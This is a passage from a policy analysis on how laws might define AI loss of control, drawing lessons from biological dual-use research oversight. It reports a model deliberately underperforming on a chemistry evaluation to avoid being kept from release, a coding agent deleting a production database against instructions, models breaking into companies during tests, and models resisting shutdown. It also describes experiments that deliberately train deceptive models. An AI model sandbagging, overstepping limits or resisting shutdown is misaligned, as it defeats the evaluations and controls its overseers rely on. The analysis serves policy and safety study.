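That threshold is too high to help with early warning. The 12 scenarios ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, all far above it, and none of the AI incidents companies disclosed in 2026 seems to have come close. The Hugging Face breach would therefore count as a deviation, the same category as a chatbot that writes too many words.

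Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Their graph therefore doesn't separate an expensive blackout that engineers end within an hour from an agent that has done little damage but that nobody can remove, even though the agent is the clearer case of lost control.

A law could keep the three degrees but measure persistence directly, by checking whether ordinary controls worked. The table shows one way to do this, using illustrative wording and duties that Stix and colleagues did not propose.

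| Degree | Possible legal wording | Possible duty |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | The system exceeded its permissions or ignored an instruction, and staff corrected it with ordinary controls | Keep a record; report it if the system entered another organization's computers or weakened its own monitoring |
| Bounded | Ordinary controls failed, or the damage exceeded $1.4 billion, but people can still contain the system | Report it at once and suspend similar systems until a review |
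| Strict | People have permanently lost the ability to contain the system, with consequences as severe as extinction | Assess and reduce the risk beforehand |

Stix and colleagues mention a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions not to change anything. Under this wording, the company would have to record the incident as a deviation but not report it. The strict degree has no reporting duty because there might be no one alive to file a report.

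### The case for rules that cover only misuse

Governments have long experience with people who intend harm, and a developer can test whether its model would help with each step of an attack.

Researchers can also run controlled experiments on misuse. Chan and colleagues describe a randomized study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A regulator could base a threshold on results like these. Nobody has run a comparable experiment that shows how likely a model is to escape control in ordinary use.

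A narrower law might also pass sooner. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* observes that policymakers are starting to address misuse but are less aware of misalignment, where a system's behavior diverges from what its developers or users intended. Legislators who agree about bioweapons could pass a law on them now and return to loss of control when the tests are better.

### The case against leaving loss of control out

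The advantage in measurement is smaller than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a 2025 meeting where experts said that AI's effect on biological capability was also hard to measure, partly because laboratory work depends on practical skill. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had used models from 2022.

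The political advantage is also doubtful. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a law that names evasion of control, so naming it does not seem to have lost the law many votes. Congress may be different, but several of the federal bills now also cover loss of control.

A rule that covers only misuse would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins, because no user told the models to attack the affected organizations. Stix and colleagues add that ordinary malfunctions could cause a loss of control even if researchers solved misalignment completely.

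Misuse rules also depend on tests that a misaligned model could fail on purpose. CSIS describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a model's knowledge of chemistry and let it see a warning that too high a score would rule out its release. The model reasoned that it should deliberately answer only some of the questions correctly. Even a regulator who cared only about chemical weapons would need to know whether a model was hiding its abilities in this way.

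CSIS stresses that researchers staged this experiment to provoke bad behavior and that it doesn't show how models behave in normal use. Under a ban or licensing rule, an unreliable test could block a safe product. A definition that covers only misuse is therefore easier to defend for those rules than for requirements to test and report.

### What authors who draw on biology recommend

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the most detailed proposals, which is to sort new biological data into five levels by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous skills. Most data would be in the lowest level and remain unrestricted. The highest level would include data on changes that make a virus with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) argues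 for acting early because nobody can recall such data once it is on the open web.

They draw four lessons from the history of research oversight:

- Rules should be clear enough that reviewers treat similar cases alike. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize the phrase "reasonably anticipated" for leaving too much to local judgment.
- A neutral body should enforce them, not the agency that funds the research.
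- Scientists should get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal.
- The rules should cover everyone, including scientists without government money.

All four would apply equally well to a rule on loss of control. The second is the hardest to achieve because AI companies still run most of the tests on their own models.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis go much further by classifying research on powerful generative AI in general as DURC. They rewrite the seven experimental effects for language models, but some of the translations are strained. For instance, they translate changing the hosts a pathogen can infect as making attacks cheap enough for more people to attempt. The government created the DURC category to separate a small part of biology from the rest, and a version that covers nearly all research on language models would lose that benefit.

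Their recommendations are more useful than the classification. They want standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent human testers to look for unintentional harm, and the results published alongside the model. They also warn against repeating the language of biology guidance that told scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* would require biosafety certification before people could use AI models with sufficiently dangerous biological capabilities. Like Bloomfield and colleagues, it addresses AI's effect on biology, not AI that escapes control. The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* extends the comparison to loss of control. It mentions models that conceal information and prepare to prevent their own demise, and calls for a more serious government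 response, but it is a warning and gives much less detail about what a rule should say.

### Safety research that a broad rule could catch

Some researchers deliberately train models to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic compares this to studying a disease in mice. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from Anthropic, describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a model to pursue a bad goal, such as telling users that it hates them, and then train it to be helpful and harmless. They label every training conversation as training and let the model reason in a private scratchpad that doesn't affect its reward. They then change the label to real use and check whether the bad goal returns.

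If researchers produce a model that behaves well only during training, they can use it to test whether safety methods detect or remove the deception. But they have also made a model that deceives its trainers, so the experiment would be covered by a ban worded like the 2025 gain-of-function order, on research that "seeks or achieves" a greater ability to evade oversight.

This can easily happen in biology. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that about 24 percent of the publications it identified on gain-of-function and loss-of-function research were related to vaccines. It warned that restricting gain-of-function research would also restrict less risky work, because scientists often do the two together. The tuberculosis suspensions of 2025 were an example.

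Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument that a particular AI bill would stop this kind of safety research. The closest is *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, a forum post that raises the question of how anyone could test proposed safety methods if such experiments were banned. Others on AI safety forums have used the comparison to gain-of-function research to argue that the experiments are too dangerous.

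Current American laws pose little threat to this research. SB 53 doesn't forbid experiments, and its reporting clause on deception excludes tests designed to elicit that behavior. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition is less clear, because a model trained to deceive may be doing what its designers intended but could still count as one that "subverts oversight". The danger would be much greater if Congress attached a ban to such a definition.

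The 2023 Anthropic proposal admits that the research means building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist", but argues that this was acceptable because even the best models could not yet do significant harm. That argument is much weaker now that models have broken into real companies during tests. The research is still valuable, but its safety now depends on how well the researchers contain the models.

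### A worked illustration with 1,000 projects

A calculation with invented error rates can show how much expert review changes the trade-off between missing dangerous projects and covering harmless ones. Of 1,000 projects, 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. A narrow definition misses 40 percent of the dangerous projects and covers 2 percent of the harmless ones. A broad definition misses 10 percent and covers 20 percent.

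The government could ban everything a definition covers, or it could use the broad definition to select projects for expert review and stop only those the reviewers judge dangerous. The last two rows of the table assume that the reviewers misjudge 10 or 30 percent of dangerous projects and the same share of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped | Harmless projects reviewed, then cleared |
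|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Broad ban | 1 | 198 | 0 |
| Broad review, reviewers wrong 10% of the time | 2 | 20 | 178 |
| Broad review, reviewers wrong 30% of the time | 4 | 59 | 139 |

The choice between a broad review and the narrow ban depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. With good reviewers, the review misses half as many dangerous projects as the ban without stopping more harmless ones. With poor reviewers, it misses about as many dangerous projects and stops three times as many harmless ones.

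Experienced reviewers can disagree widely about how risky the same project is. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 reviewers to assess up to four real student projects each. For some projects, the ratings covered four of the five possible risk levels. The reviewers' estimates of how much synthetic biology research could be dual use research of concern (DURC) ranged from 3 to 100 percent.

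The study can't show how often the experts were wrong, because nobody knows the true risk of the projects. The experts also worked alone, while institutions normally use committees. But experts who disagree this much can't all be right, and Greene and colleagues point out that small committees at different institutions may reach different decisions about similar projects. Reviewers assessing loss-of-control risk would probably disagree at least as much, since they have less experience and no settled definition.

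### Drafting choices and what they cost

The last two rows of the table combine wide screening with narrow restriction. According to Nextgov, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described the 2026 biology policy in similar terms, saying that some research is too risky to pursue and that the whole biomedical field must assess and monitor risks. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends a quick review for low-risk projects and a fuller one for high-consequence work, partly to prevent "oversight fatigue".

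The main drawbacks are delays to harmless projects and, if too many alarms are false, a loss of trust. The Federation of American Scientists cites BioWatch, a US program to detect biological attacks on cities, as an example. Natural microbes often set off its alarms.

A narrow restriction can also limit what the government may do in an emergency. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. A law could reduce this problem by leaving the government's other powers in place.

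*A residual clause* covers dangers that the drafters did not name. The EU code's version requires companies to look for other risks on a similar scale to the four it names. Such a clause might have helped with horsepox. The drawback is uncertainty about what the clause covers. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem with proposals to pause AI that improves itself, because it is unclear whether they would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. Such uncertainty is tolerable in a duty to look for risks, but not in a ban with penalties.

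*Fixed revision dates* would keep a definition from going out of date the way the list of 15 agents did. Bloomfield and colleagues want their proposed board to revisit its rules regularly because AI and data collection are changing quickly. But each revision makes the rules somewhat less predictable for companies and gives lobbyists a chance to weaken the definition. California's legislature could fairly easily add "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" to the yearly review of SB 53's other definitions.

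*Audits of negative findings* check the projects that someone has declared safe. In the illustration, the narrow definition leaves 974 projects unflagged, four of them dangerous. A random audit of a quarter of the unflagged projects, the most that the 2026 biology policy allows, would cover about 244 projects and find one dangerous project on average, even if the auditors made no mistakes. Audits would be more practical for AI because there are few frontier models. An auditor could recheck every finding that a new model poses no serious risk of evasion, but would need access to the model and its logs.

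An exemption for defensive research would protect scientists who build misaligned models to study them. But if the exemption depends on the purpose of the work, almost anyone can claim it. The FDA similarly appealed to purpose when it defended its Omicron experiments.

An exemption that depends on containment would be harder to abuse. The law could require researchers to keep the model off the internet, limit its tools, log what it does and not release it. Small research groups would have to spend time and money on this, and the containment could still fail, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Someone outside the research team should therefore check the containment before the experiment starts.
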